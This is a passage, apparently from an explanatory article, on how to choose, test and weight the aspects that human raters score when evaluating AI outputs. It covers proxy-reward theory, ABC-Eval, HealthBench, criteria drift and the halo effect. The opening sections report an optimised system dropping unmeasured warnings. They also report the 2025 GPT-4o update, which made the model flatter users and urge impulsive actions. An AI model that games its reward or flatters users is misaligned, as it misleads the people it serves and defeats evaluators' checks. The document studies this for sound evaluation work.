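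In the ten-sentence example, every split between warnings and sentences on the question is on the frontier, and the worst split is worth 3.16. Maximizing the proxy $2x + y$ produces that split, because replacing a warning with a sentence on the question always gains two points and loses one. The system therefore removes every warning, just as it did when nobody rated warnings. Even $1.1x + y$ would have this effect.

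The outcome is very different if the proxy has diminishing returns. With $2\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, the weights are still wrong by a factor of two, but the system stops at eight sentences on the question and two warnings. These answers are worth 4.24, which is better than the starting point. A team that adds up aspect scores therefore needs to consider diminishing returns as well as the weights. A five-point scale may build in some diminishing returns if raters give a 5 once an answer has enough warnings, since extra warnings then can't raise the score.

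Cross and colleagues also examine checks on samples. In one example, an AI system controls two railway switches, which have four possible combined settings. It assigns three of the settings the same values people do, but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. A check that missed this setting would find perfect agreement. Cross and colleagues prove that in a world with continuous states, such proxies exist however small a share of disagreement the check allows.

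These results show that bad proxies are possible, not that training is likely to produce them. In *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, an informal account of the same work, Cross says that an optimist could call the constructions unnatural. Estimating the probability would require an assumption about which proxies training tends to produce. Assuming that training favours simple proxies isn't enough, because changing the definition of simplicity can make the probability of catastrophe as high or low as one likes.

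### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as seeking human approval, for instance by exploiting evaluators' quirks instead of giving better responses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. What follows relies on OpenAI's own account, which gives no test scores.

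OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

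Before the release, OpenAI had checked the model in several ways:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed datasets | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, choices between responses, and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm caused by malicious users, but also high-stakes topics such as suicide | No problem mentioned |
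| Informal testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought its behaviour slightly off |

None of the checks required for release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work had not become part of the release process. OpenAI also had not explicitly told the expert testers to look for sycophancy. Some of them were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the positive results from users, and it later said it was wrong to choose the user results.

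OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, then restored the previous version. It said in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some models before release. It also promised to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the measured results looked good.

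As in the ten-sentence example, users' ratings looked good while a quality that the release tests didn't measure got worse, and the people who sensed a problem were testers without a fixed list of questions. OpenAI switched the system back and then revised what it measured, which resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy.

OpenAI's update fits Theorem 1 less well. The training objective partly covered candour, because the primary reward signal discouraged sycophancy. The update changed the balance between signals, which is closer to the wrong trade-offs that Cross and colleagues studied. The thumbs-up data may also have rewarded agreement directly, whereas omitted qualities in the theorem decline only because the system can use their resources elsewhere. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so nobody knows whether further training would have driven candour to its minimum. The effect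 of the thumbs-up data is also uncertain, because OpenAI released several changes together.

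## How are candidate aspects found and tested?

OpenAI's release tests in April 2025 did not cover sycophancy, although its researchers already knew about the risk. The team with the medical assistant may also have left something important out of its five aspects (correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and tone), and one or two may not be worth a doctor's time. The team should therefore start with more candidates than it can use, then test them.

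### Sources of candidates

Borrowing candidate aspects from earlier taxonomies takes the least work. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) introduced ABC-Eval, a method for evaluating open-ended chatbots. The researchers read recent work on these chatbots and noted characteristics of responses that others had treated as errors, measures of quality or desirable features. A published taxonomy of chatbot errors inspired many of their candidates. They turned each candidate into a yes/no question and revised the definitions after trials with students. A borrowed list mostly reflects the failures of the systems it was based on, so it may leave out the faults of newer ones.

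Experts also reveal their criteria when they comment on drafts, often without ever having written the criteria down. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, tried to recover them from comments attached to particular passages:

1. A language model reads the comments and drafts a list of criteria. Each one states when it applies, what concern to raise and how it differs from similar criteria, and gives examples.
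2. Using this list, a model predicts what the expert wrote about a given passage and records which criteria it used.
3. A model judge compares the prediction with the actual comment and scores the match from 0 to 10.
4. A model revises the list. It can add a criterion for a concern that the predictions missed, split one that is too broad or merge duplicates. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

Across nine tasks, the average score was 2.90 without any criteria, 4.66 with the first draft of the list and 4.93 after revision. But only two tasks used comments from real reviews, and there the full method raised scores from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. The researchers constructed the comments for the other seven from existing rubrics, so there was already a clear list of criteria to recover. Six of these seven gained 2.7 points on average. Comments may also be a poor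 source of criteria about omissions, because an expert who thinks a warning is missing has no passage to mark.

The third source is people's own experience. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for answers to three prompts in their field. Five language models did the same. These are examples for the nutrition prompts:

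| Prompt | Dietitian | Person who had used a nutrition service | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast cereal | Recommends cereals below a set limit for added sugar and above set minimums for fibre and protein | Lists every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Assesses the added sugar and its possible effects |
| Crohn's disease | Gives a daily fluid target calculated from body weight | Explains what the disease is and how it affects people | Gives clear advice suited to a 25-year-old woman with the disease |
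| Weight loss | Doesn't include ketogenic diets or intermittent fasting | Gives examples of foods high in protein and low in sugar | Advises against harmful or unsustainable diets |

The dietitians often added knowledge that wasn't in the prompt. The lay users cared more about layout, plain language and cost, while the models mostly restated the prompt. The models were from 2024 or earlier and had only minimal instructions, so current ones might do better. The dietitians' criteria also need checking, because each example in the table came from a single person. Another dietitian might reject the fluid target or allow intermittent fasting.

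### Why the list changes during rating

Even a careful designer can't finish the list of aspects before anyone has seen the outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports on nine developers who used EvalGen, a tool that turns criteria into automatic checks. GPT-3.5-Turbo had extracted the names of well-known people and things from 100 tweets, and the developers had up to 40 minutes to grade the results and choose a set of checks.

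Their criteria changed as they graded, which the paper calls *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two developers, for instance, first required every extracted item to be a proper noun. After seeing outputs with varying numbers of proper nouns, both wanted to require only that most items were. The developers had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were, even though grading itself required criteria. One developer who had chosen criteria before grading said that everyone should have to look at 20 examples before choosing any.

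*Who Validates the Validators?* argues that grading for longer would not settle people's criteria, because the developers had adapted theirs to the particular outputs they saw. A new model or a reworded prompt would produce different outputs and could lead them to change their criteria again. The study was too short to test this argument, but the paper notes that teachers often revise their marking schemes as they see more students' work.

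Szymanski and colleagues also asked experts, lay users and models for criteria twice, once after showing them the prompt and again after showing them three answers to it. In the second round, experts responded to errors in the answers and lay users responded to gaps, while the models' criteria addressed neither. The criteria from all three sources became more alike because they described features of the answers. The researchers warn that criteria written at this stage may fit flawed answers too closely.

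Some revisions are therefore safer than others. If a doctor reads 20 answers and notices that several assume the patient is an adult, adding a criterion about age fills a gap in the list. But replacing "every dose is correct" with "most doses are correct" because the assistant often gets one wrong would lower the standard to match the product. The team can guard against this by having doctors write down their requirements before they read any answers, and by asking for a medical reason before relaxing one.

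Revisions also make earlier ratings harder to use. One developer twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, just to be consistent with previous grades. It would be better to revise the list on a trial batch, then fix the definitions before collecting the ratings that count. If a definition has to change later, raters should regrade the affected outputs. When the purpose is to compare two systems, the trial batch should include outputs from both, or the list will cover the faults of one system more thoroughly than those of the other. (Choosing which of the existing questions to ask next is a separate problem.)

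### Fixed lists and criteria for each prompt

A designer can ask the same questions about every output or write new criteria for each prompt. OpenAI used prompt-specific criteria for HealthBench (2025), a test of how well models handle health conversations. HealthBench took 262 physicians 11 months to create. It covers seven themes, including emergency referrals, responding under uncertainty and tasks with health data, and it groups results under accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following. In the part used in *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026), the source of these figures, each conversation had 10.5 criteria on average.

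A model, GPT-4.1, judges whether a response meets each criterion. In a check on 60,896 examples, it agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of the seven themes. Specific criteria may make judging easier because they already contain some of the expertise. For example, a criterion can state the right dose, which a judge asked only whether an answer is "accurate" would have to know.

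The drawback is that someone has to write criteria for every new prompt. Health-SCORE is meant to avoid this by reusing a shorter list. Yang and colleagues took the HealthBench criteria for tasks with health data, such as turning a parent's description of an ear infection into a clinical note. They grouped criteria with similar meanings, then worked with domain experts to refine the groups into 29 reusable criteria. For example, a criterion forbidding invented laboratory results and another requiring accurate patient details both became part of a general rule against unsupported claims. Two experts checked 500 group assignments, about a tenth of the total, and agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.9.

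Many of the 29 criteria apply only to some prompts. For example, one is that the answer should provide a combination therapy, which would penalise a correct answer that recommends a single drug. A language model therefore rates each criterion's relevance to the prompt from 1 to 5, and the system keeps those that score above a fixed threshold, an average of 11.5 criteria per prompt. These selections matched the physicians' criteria 83% of the time.

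Selecting only the relevant criteria made a large difference when Yang and colleagues used them to guide models. On the health data tasks, GPT-5 scored 0.486 with all 29 criteria in its prompt and 0.597 with only the relevant ones, as measured by the physicians' original criteria. On a harder set of 1,000 conversations, the improvement was smaller, from 0.397 to 0.429. The model was using the criteria to write answers, so the result doesn't show that irrelevant questions make human raters less accurate, though they would certainly take up raters' time.

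Reusable criteria still need weights. In training, Health-SCORE averages the scores for the selected criteria:

$$r = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} s_c$$

Here $C$ is the set of selected criteria. A desirable criterion scores 1 if the answer meets it, an undesirable one scores −1 if it applies, and either scores 0 otherwise. Suppose $C$ contains ten desirable criteria and an undesirable one about harmful advice. An answer that meets nine of the ten but includes harmful advice gets $(9-1)/11$, or 0.73, the same as a harmless answer that meets eight. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights ignore differences in severity, though they used HealthBench's own weights when evaluating the models.

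A fixed list also helps the medical team test its questions. If raters apply the same question to hundreds of answers, the team can measure how well the raters agree and whether the question adds information. A criterion that applies to only one prompt gives much less data for these tests.

### The ABC-Eval study

Finch and colleagues tested their candidates on 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, 100 per chatbot. The conversations were about 30 messages long. Raters marked every chatbot message for 16 behaviours, such as contradicting itself or ignoring the user.

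For comparison, raters also judged eight broader qualities, including consistency, relevance and overall quality. They scored both the whole conversation and each chatbot message from 1 to 5, and they compared conversations in pairs. With the 16 behaviours, this produced 40 labels per conversation.

Several trials shaped the format of the behaviour questions. In the first, raters had to track four to nine labels at a time. They said this was too much, and their agreement was low. Finch and colleagues then split the labels into tasks of one to four. Among raters with a graduate-level education, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.50, although the conversations also changed between trials. In the full study, raters had to pass a short training course for each task.

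### Rater agreement and predictive validity

The first test was whether different raters gave the same label. A second person rated 100 of the conversations, and raters agreed more on most of the behaviours than on most of the general qualities, whichever method they had used to judge the qualities. This makes sense, since "Did the chatbot contradict something it said earlier?" leaves less room for interpretation than a five-point scale for consistency. Agreement on insults and incomprehensible messages was hard to estimate because both were rare.

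The next test was *predictive validity*, or how well a behaviour predicts an independent judgement of overall quality. For each behaviour, Finch and colleagues fitted a straight line:

$$Q_i = a + b x_i + e_i$$

$Q_i$ is the overall quality score for conversation $i$, $x_i$ is the share of the chatbot's messages that showed the behaviour, and $e_i$ is the part of the score that the line doesn't explain. The measure of success is $R^2$, the share of the variation in quality scores that the behaviour accounts for. The students who had talked to the chatbots gave the quality scores and other people labelled the behaviours, so the halo effect couldn't produce a relationship between the two. Finch and colleagues also tested whether the behaviours predicted which of two conversations a student had preferred.

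Empathy, relevance and consistency were all substantially related to quality. Contradicting common sense was one of the strongest predictors. Using facts correctly and getting them wrong were both poor predictors. The students may not have noticed false statements, because they were chatting about whatever they liked and had little reason to look anything up.

### Sensitivity to differences between systems

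An evaluation that compares systems needs aspects on which the systems differ measurably. Finch and colleagues counted how many of the six possible pairs of their four chatbots differed on each label at the 5% significance level. They used only 32 conversations per chatbot, to make the comparison with the paired choices fair. They don't give a reason for keeping or dropping each behaviour, but their discussion of the final set covers only 12 of the 16, so they presumably dropped the other four.

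| Behaviour | What the chatbot's message does | Pairs separated (of 6) | In the final set |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Uninterpretable | Is hard to understand | 3 | Yes |
| Antisocial | Insults, expresses hatred or is very vulgar | 0 | Yes |
| Preference information | Expresses the chatbot's likes, wishes or values | 4 | Apparently not |
| Life information | Describes the chatbot's life or experiences | 2 | Apparently not |
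| Empathetic | Responds suitably to someone's emotions | 3 | Yes |
| Lack of empathy | Misreads emotions or responds badly to them | 5 | Yes |
| Commonsense contradiction | Contradicts common knowledge | 2 | Yes |
| Fact usage | Uses expert or encyclopedic knowledge correctly | 5 | Yes |
| Fact contradiction | Gets such knowledge wrong or invents it | 6 | Yes |
| Self-contradiction | Contradicts the chatbot's earlier messages | 5 | Yes |
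| Partner contradiction | Contradicts or misremembers what the user said | 1 | Yes |
| Redundant | Repeats earlier information inappropriately | 3 | Yes |
| Ignore | Ignores what the user just said | 2 | Yes |
| Irrelevant | Interrupts with unrelated information | 2 | Yes |
| Follow-up | Builds on the previous message or asks about it | 5 | Apparently not |
| Topic switch | Introduces a new topic | 5 | Apparently not |

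The 16 behaviours separated 3.3 pairs on average, about as many as the scales for individual messages (3.25). The scales for whole conversations separated 2.25 and the paired choices 0.75. The evidence for choosing behaviours over message-level scales must therefore come mostly from the other tests.

Small counts are weak evidence because chance alone can produce them. If six independent comparisons each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm would occur about a quarter of the time. A low count may also reflect the systems tested rather than the question. Finch and colleagues suggest that their four chatbots may have contradicted users about equally often by coincidence, in which case partner contradiction might separate other chatbots well.

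A question can also separate systems without showing which is better. Follow-up and topic switch each separated five pairs, but a chatbot that changes the subject more often isn't necessarily worse. A designer who only wants to tell systems apart would keep these questions, but one who wants to know which system is better might drop them.

### What each aspect adds

Two aspects can each predict quality well and still give the same information. *Incremental validity* is the extra predictive value of an aspect once the others are known. Suppose clarity and tone each have a correlation of 0.5 with overall quality. Either alone then gives an $R^2$ of 0.25. If $r$ is the correlation between them, using both gives

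$$R^2 = \frac{2 \times 0.5^2}{1 + r}$$

With $r = 0.3$, the result is 0.38, so the second aspect adds 0.13. With $r = 0.9$, the result is 0.26, so the second aspect adds only about 0.01 but would still take up rater time.

Examining pairs one by one isn't practical with 16 aspects. Finch and colleagues used *backward stepwise regression*, which starts with a model containing all the aspects and, at each step, removes the one whose removal worsens the prediction least. They kept the 100 best combinations at each step, because removing the apparently weakest aspect first doesn't always lead to the best smaller set.

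They measured the damage with adjusted $R^2$. The ordinary $R^2$ never falls when an aspect is added, even one made of random numbers, so the adjusted version includes a penalty for the number of aspects $p$ relative to the number of conversations $n$:

$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1 - (1-R^2)\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}$$

Together, the behaviours explained more of the variation in quality than any other method. Seven of them clearly added information of their own: lack of empathy, empathy, self-contradiction, redundancy, irrelevance, commonsense contradiction and ignoring the user. Scales for individual messages also gave fairly distinct information, but scales for whole conversations overlapped much more.

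Part of that overlap may come from how the ratings were collected. Raters scored individual messages in eight separate tasks, one for each scale. For whole conversations, one person scored all eight scales in a single task, so the halo effect could have influenced every score. The study therefore can't show how much of the overlap would remain if different people had scored each quality of a whole conversation.

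### Cost and the final choice

The last consideration was time. The table shows the median time to rate one conversation, and its last column shows how many conversations a team could rate in 100 hours at that speed.

| Method | Minutes per conversation | Conversations in 100 hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Final set of behaviours | 15.2 | 395 |
| All 16 behaviours | 25.6 | 234 |
| Eight scales for each message | 19.9 | 301 |
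| Eight scales for the whole conversation | 2.8 | 2,135 |
| Choice between conversations on eight qualities | 4.4 | 1,379 |

Dropping behaviours cut the time by about 40%, but the final set still took more than five times as long as scoring whole conversations. Finch and colleagues recommend scoring whole conversations to measure overall quality, and using the behaviours, or a relevant selection of them, to find specific strengths and weaknesses.

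No single test determined the final set. Preference and life information were poor predictors of quality, which may explain why they were left out, but fact usage and fact contradiction were also poor predictors and were kept. Fact contradiction did distinguish the chatbots in all six pairs, and most people evaluating a chatbot would want to know whether it invents facts.

The study's findings may not hold in other settings. It used regressions on the same conversations both to choose aspects and to measure their value, and those conversations came from only four chatbots, all from 2021 or earlier. Another team should rerun the tests on its own outputs before adopting the list.

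### When two aspects can be merged

Correlations between aspects are a quicker way to look for overlap. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) calculated them from existing human ratings for several kinds of text generation. They used Kendall's tau, which depends on how often the ratings for two aspects put a pair of outputs in the same order. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means the order is the same for 75% of pairs.

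Most of the correlations were low (under 0.3) or moderate (0.3 to 0.5). The highest was 0.76, between how interesting and how enjoyable a chatbot was to talk to, so a designer could probably merge those two questions. But avoiding repetition, asking questions and making sense had low correlations with most other qualities, so one score could not represent all the qualities.

Translation evaluation has already merged aspects. An earlier study found a correlation of 0.69 between fluency and adequacy, which is how fully a translation conveys the original meaning. Sai and colleagues say this correlation justifies the decision of WMT, a regular comparison of translation systems, to ask raters for only one overall score. They argue that the lower correlations for other tasks don't justify doing the same.

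The difference is smaller than it looks, because the translation figure is a Pearson correlation, which tends to be larger than Kendall's tau for the same data. If scores followed a normal distribution, a tau of 0.5 would correspond to a Pearson correlation of about 0.71. Some of the "moderate" pairs may therefore overlap about as much as fluency and adequacy do.

Unreliable ratings also make aspects look more distinct than they are. If a rating has a reliability of 0.5, half of the variation in its scores is noise. Two such ratings of exactly the same quality would have a correlation of only about 0.5. Rater agreement was between 0.63 and 0.71 in some of the datasets, but was not reported for others. A low correlation is good evidence of two separate aspects only when raters agree well on each of them.

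Distinct aspects can also correlate highly because of the halo effect or the particular systems in the sample. The exceptions may also matter more than the general pattern. For example, if 95% of clear medical answers were accurate, a team that merged clarity and accuracy couldn't identify the clear answers that were dangerously wrong. Merging clarity with tone would be much less risky.

### Aspects that the tests discard wrongly

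The main objection to choosing aspects by how well they predict overall quality is that the method repeats the mistakes of the people who judge quality. If patients miss wrong doses, as the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most factual errors, dose accuracy will add nothing to the regression's predictions. The team would then remove the question about dose accuracy, even though it was the only one that could have exposed the problem.

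Rare harms would be at risk even if raters noticed every one. For an error that occurs in a share $p$ of answers and lowers the score by $d$ points, the share of variation it explains is

$$R^2 = \frac{p(1-p)d^2}{\text{variance of the scores}}$$

Suppose the scores have a variance of 1. If one answer in 200 contains a dangerous dose that lowers its score by two points, the dose explains 2% of the variance. A layout fault that lowers the scores of half the answers by half a point explains 6%, so the layout question looks three times as valuable by this measure. If the team rated 100 randomly chosen answers, there would also be a 61% chance that none contained a dangerous dose.

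ABC-Eval had this problem with antisocial messages, which were so rare that the question about them didn't distinguish any of the chatbots from each other. Finch and colleagues still reported it. They warned that the students who talked to the chatbots had been cooperative, which partly explains the low rate, and that similar chatbots reliably produce offensive language when users provoke them.

But predictive validity needn't be the only reason to include an aspect. A team can include a rare, severe harm because of the consequences of missing it. One developer who used EvalGen similarly distinguished criteria that an output can acceptably fail from those it "must absolutely pass". For the medical assistant, dose safety belongs in the second group whatever the regression shows. The team can reserve predictive tests for aspects such as tone and layout, where patients' opinions are a reasonable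 guide.

It can also change the judgement that the aspects must predict. If doctors look up every dose before deciding how good an answer is, wrong doses should lower the overall score. This deals with overlooked errors but not with rare ones, and it takes more of the doctors' time.

Dose safety still needs a test, because a question is useless if raters can't answer it. The team could use *perturbations*, which are changes that make one quality of a text worse and leave the others the same, such as changing the name of a film's director. Sai and colleagues used them to test automatic measures, but also asked people how far the changes would lower their scores. The medical team could take 50 safe answers, multiply one dose in each by ten, and mix them with unaltered answers. If doctors caught only 30, the team would know that the doctors miss about 40% of such errors, even if dangerous doses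 were too rare in ordinary answers to measure this directly.

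## How many aspects can one rater judge well, and in how much detail?

A doctor who catches most wrong doses when rating only dose safety may catch fewer when also rating completeness, relevance, clarity and tone. More questions take more attention, and the answer to one can influence the answer to the next. The medical team also has to decide whether doctors should rate answers as a whole or sentence by sentence.

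### The halo effect

Raters' general impressions can influence their scores for separate aspects. Psychologists have studied this halo effect since at least 1920, when Edward Thorndike described a "constant error" in ratings. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) describes two ways the effect can arise. A rater may notice that one aspect is very good or very bad and adjust the other scores to match, or may form an opinion of the whole and give every aspect a similar score.

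Suppose a medical answer is very clear but contains a serious mistake, and deserves a 5 for clarity and a 2 for correctness. If a doctor rating it lets each aspect influence the score for the other, they might give it a 4 and a 3. The average is still 3.5, so a team that looks only at averages wouldn't notice the change, even though the higher correctness score makes the mistake look less serious.

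A high correlation between ratings of two aspects doesn't prove a halo effect, because clear answers may also be more accurate. The distractor test, in which raters marked irrelevant answers down for factual errors too, is more convincing. Another way to test for one is to collect the same ratings twice, once with all the aspects in one task and once in separate tasks, and compare the results.

### Rating aspects together and separately

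Ito and Kashima made this comparison with human-written texts. Workers on Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing site, wrote 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles for a job application. Workers then scored the texts from 1 to 5 for coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. They scored one aspect per task in the separate condition and all five, in random order, in the joint condition. For each aspect, every text received 100 scores in the separate condition and either 74 or 100 in the joint condition.

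| | Reviews, separate | Reviews, joint | Profiles, separate | Profiles, joint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average score | 3.64 | 3.64 | 3.43 | 3.45 |
| Variance between a worker's scores for different aspects of one text | 0.538 | 0.338 | 0.558 | 0.404 |
| Variance between a worker's scores for different texts on one aspect | 0.947 | 0.744 | 1.019 | 0.907 |

Joint rating hardly changed the average score, but it reduced the variance between aspects by 37% for reviews and 28% for profiles. Ito and Kashima attribute this to the halo effect. Workers in the joint condition also gave fewer 1s and 5s, which made the scores of different texts more alike too and may explain part of the reduction. Dividing the variance between aspects by the variance between texts roughly adjusts for this, and the ratio still falls by about a fifth in both datasets.

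The separate tasks also ran on different days. A worker whose standards changed from day to day would have given more varied scores for that reason alone, so the size of the halo effect in this experiment is uncertain.

*RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) found a much larger difference for one pair of aspects. In its experiment, three systems turned lists of facts about restaurants into short descriptions. Crowdworkers judged 100 outputs per system on naturalness (could a native speaker have produced this?), informativeness (does it include all the useful facts on the list?) and overall quality. The researchers tried several answer formats. The table shows the correlations for a six-point scale and for the RankME method, in which raters score several outputs relative to a reference text and to each other.

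| Correlation between | Six-point scale, joint | Six-point scale, separate | RankME, joint | RankME, separate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Naturalness and quality | 0.54 | −0.01 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Informativeness and quality | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Informativeness and naturalness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.09 | −0.08 |

When raters judged each aspect in a separate task, the correlation between naturalness and quality disappeared, but the one between informativeness and quality rose. Novikova and colleagues suggest that informativeness and quality stayed correlated because raters saw the list of facts in both tasks. The researchers hid the list from people rating naturalness, who didn't need it. Since people rated naturalness separately and without seeing the facts, we can't tell how much of the drop came from each change.

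Rater agreement provides stronger evidence of a halo effect. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, a coefficient for numerical scores on which 1 means perfect agreement. When raters used the six-point scale to judge all the aspects together, agreement was only 0.07 for naturalness and 0.02 for quality, yet their scores for the two aspects had a correlation of 0.54. Real differences between outputs can't explain much of this correlation, because raters responding to them would have agreed with each other more. More likely, each rater formed a personal impression of an output and used it for both scores.

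Separate tasks improved agreement in eight of the nine combinations of aspect and answer format. With RankME, agreement on quality rose from 0.10 to 0.68. Agreement on naturalness was still only 0.12 with the six-point scale, so noise may explain some of the missing correlation there.

*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) reports a larger competition between text generators, in which the same researchers used separate tasks. Sheff2 came first of 21 systems for naturalness but shared last place for quality. Its descriptions were short and fluent, but only 26% of them conveyed exactly the facts on the list. Given a coffee shop with a customer rating of 3 out of 5, it called the place a pub and left out the rating. People judging naturalness couldn't see the list, so they had no reason to mark the sentence down. TR2 got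 the facts right in 73% of its outputs but shared last place for naturalness.

No rater in the competition judged both aspects at once, so nobody knows how these systems would have ranked if raters had. But the results show how much a single score could hide. A fluent medical answer that leaves out a warning has the same mix of strengths and weaknesses as Sheff2's descriptions.

Separate tasks cost more because someone has to read the output again each time. Ito and Kashima paid $0.02 for a rating of one aspect and $0.05 for all five together, so five separate ratings cost twice as much. The difference may be larger for long answers, where reading takes more of the time. A team could separate only some aspects, such as by giving correctness its own task and asking about clarity and tone together.

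### Correcting joint ratings afterwards

A team that already has joint ratings can try to remove the halo effect statistically. Ito and Kashima's basic model treats worker $j$'s score for aspect $m$ of text $i$ as a normally distributed number with the mean

$$t_i + q_i^{(m)} + b_j + c^{(m)}$$

Here $t_i$ is the general quality of the text, $q_i^{(m)}$ is how much better or worse the text is on this aspect, $b_j$ is how generous the worker is, and $c^{(m)}$ is how generously people score this aspect. The model has no term for a worker who happens to like one particular text.

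The corrected model therefore replaces $t_i + b_j$ with an impression, $\mu_{ij}$, which varies around that value for each combination of worker and text:

$$\mu_{ij} \sim N(t_i + b_j,\ 1)$$

The worker's impression of a text affects all five of their scores for it. If one worker scores a review two points above everyone else on every aspect, the model can attribute this to a single favourable impression, whereas the basic model would treat it as five separate pieces of evidence that the review is good. Ito and Kashima also assume that the random variation in scores is the same for every aspect.

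To test the models, they treated the averages of the 100 separate ratings as the true values and tried to estimate them from the joint ratings of five to ten workers. For the general quality of reviews, the corrected model did better than the basic model with every number of workers. With five workers, its correlation with the true values was 0.42, compared with 0.34 for the basic model. With ten, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.31. For profiles, the corrected model did better in five of the six tests.

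The results for individual aspects were mixed. With five workers, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.35 for the coherence of reviews but fell from 0.52 to 0.33 for writing style. The correction may therefore help with a single combined score, but a team that wants to know about particular faults would do better to collect separate ratings.

The model also can't remove an impression that all the raters share. If a confident tone makes every doctor think better of an answer and score it higher, the model will include the increase in $t_i$ as if it reflected higher quality.

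### What another question adds to a combined score

Teams sometimes ask about several aspects and average the scores, in the hope that the errors will cancel out. The halo effect limits how far this can work. Suppose a rater scores $m$ aspects, the error in each score has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors in any two scores have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the total error is then $m\sigma^2$ for the individual errors plus $m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$ for the correlations between them. Taking the average divides the total error by $m$ and its variance by $m^2$:

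$$\text{error variance of the average} = \sigma^2 \times \frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}$$

The table gives this variance as a multiple of the error variance for a single score.

| Number of aspects | Independent errors ($\rho = 0$) | $\rho = 0.3$ | $\rho = 0.6$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Limit for very many | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

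If the errors in a rater's scores for different aspects have a correlation of 0.6 (a value chosen for illustration), averaging the scores for four aspects instead of using one reduces the error variance by 30%. Averaging eight reduces it by 35%. Adding more aspects can't reduce it by more than 40%, because the remaining error comes from the rater's overall impression, which affects every score.

A second rater would help more. If the two raters' errors are independent, averaging their scores for one aspect reduces the variance to 0.50. Split forms, in which each rater answers only some of the questions, also take advantage of this. But the real gain may be smaller, because two doctors who are both misled by a confident tone don't make independent errors.

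The formula applies only to a combined score. A team that wants to know whether its answers are unclear or inaccurate needs to ask raters about both, however strongly the errors are correlated. Averaging the two scores doesn't make either one more accurate. In the earlier example, where a 5 and a 2 became a 4 and a 3, the average was right even though both scores were wrong.

### How many questions are too many?

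Adding questions may also make each answer less accurate. Survey researchers call it *satisficing* when people give an answer that is just good enough to move on, such as choosing the same score for every question. *Rating scales institutionalise a network of logical errors and conceptual problems* argues that people often take mental shortcuts when they face a long series of short, broadly worded items, because answering each one properly would mean recalling and weighing many occasions. Its argument is about psychological questionnaires, and it doesn't report an experiment with raters of AI outputs.

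Experiments in medical education come closer to the medical team's problem. In these experiments, examiners watch a student or paramedic deal with a patient and then rate several skills. *Optimizing assessors' mental workload in rater-based assessment* (Paravattil and Wilby, 2019) reviewed six experiments on examiners' workload, four of which varied the number of questions.

| Raters | Comparison | Result with fewer questions |
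|---|---|---|
| Senior students | Two or seven aspects | Noticed more relevant behaviour, distinguished performances better and agreed more |
| Experienced assessors | Two or seven aspects | Agreed more |
| Paramedic educators | Two or six aspects | Gave more feedback and more reliable scores |
| Assessors of clinical exams | 20 or 40 yes/no items | No difference in accuracy or agreement |

*Asking for Less and Getting More* (2018) describes the experiment with 87 paramedic educators. Of these, 23 rated all six aspects of four performances. The others formed three groups of 21 or 22, and each group rated two aspects. The researchers then randomly combined ratings from the three groups into complete sets. The two-aspect forms gave better results, but each complete set required three people to watch the performance instead of one.

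The researchers who ran the experiment with experienced assessors also asked them how they coped with their workload. Paravattil and Wilby report that the assessors set priorities, simplified the task and tried to ignore what seemed unimportant. Someone who fills in a long form may therefore be judging fewer aspects than the form lists, and the designer won't know which ones.

The result for yes/no items suggests that the number of questions is a poor measure of difficulty. Checking whether a student took the patient's blood pressure is probably easier than rating the student's communication. But the raters' average accuracy was 86%, and Paravattil and Wilby warn that the experiment could have missed small differences.

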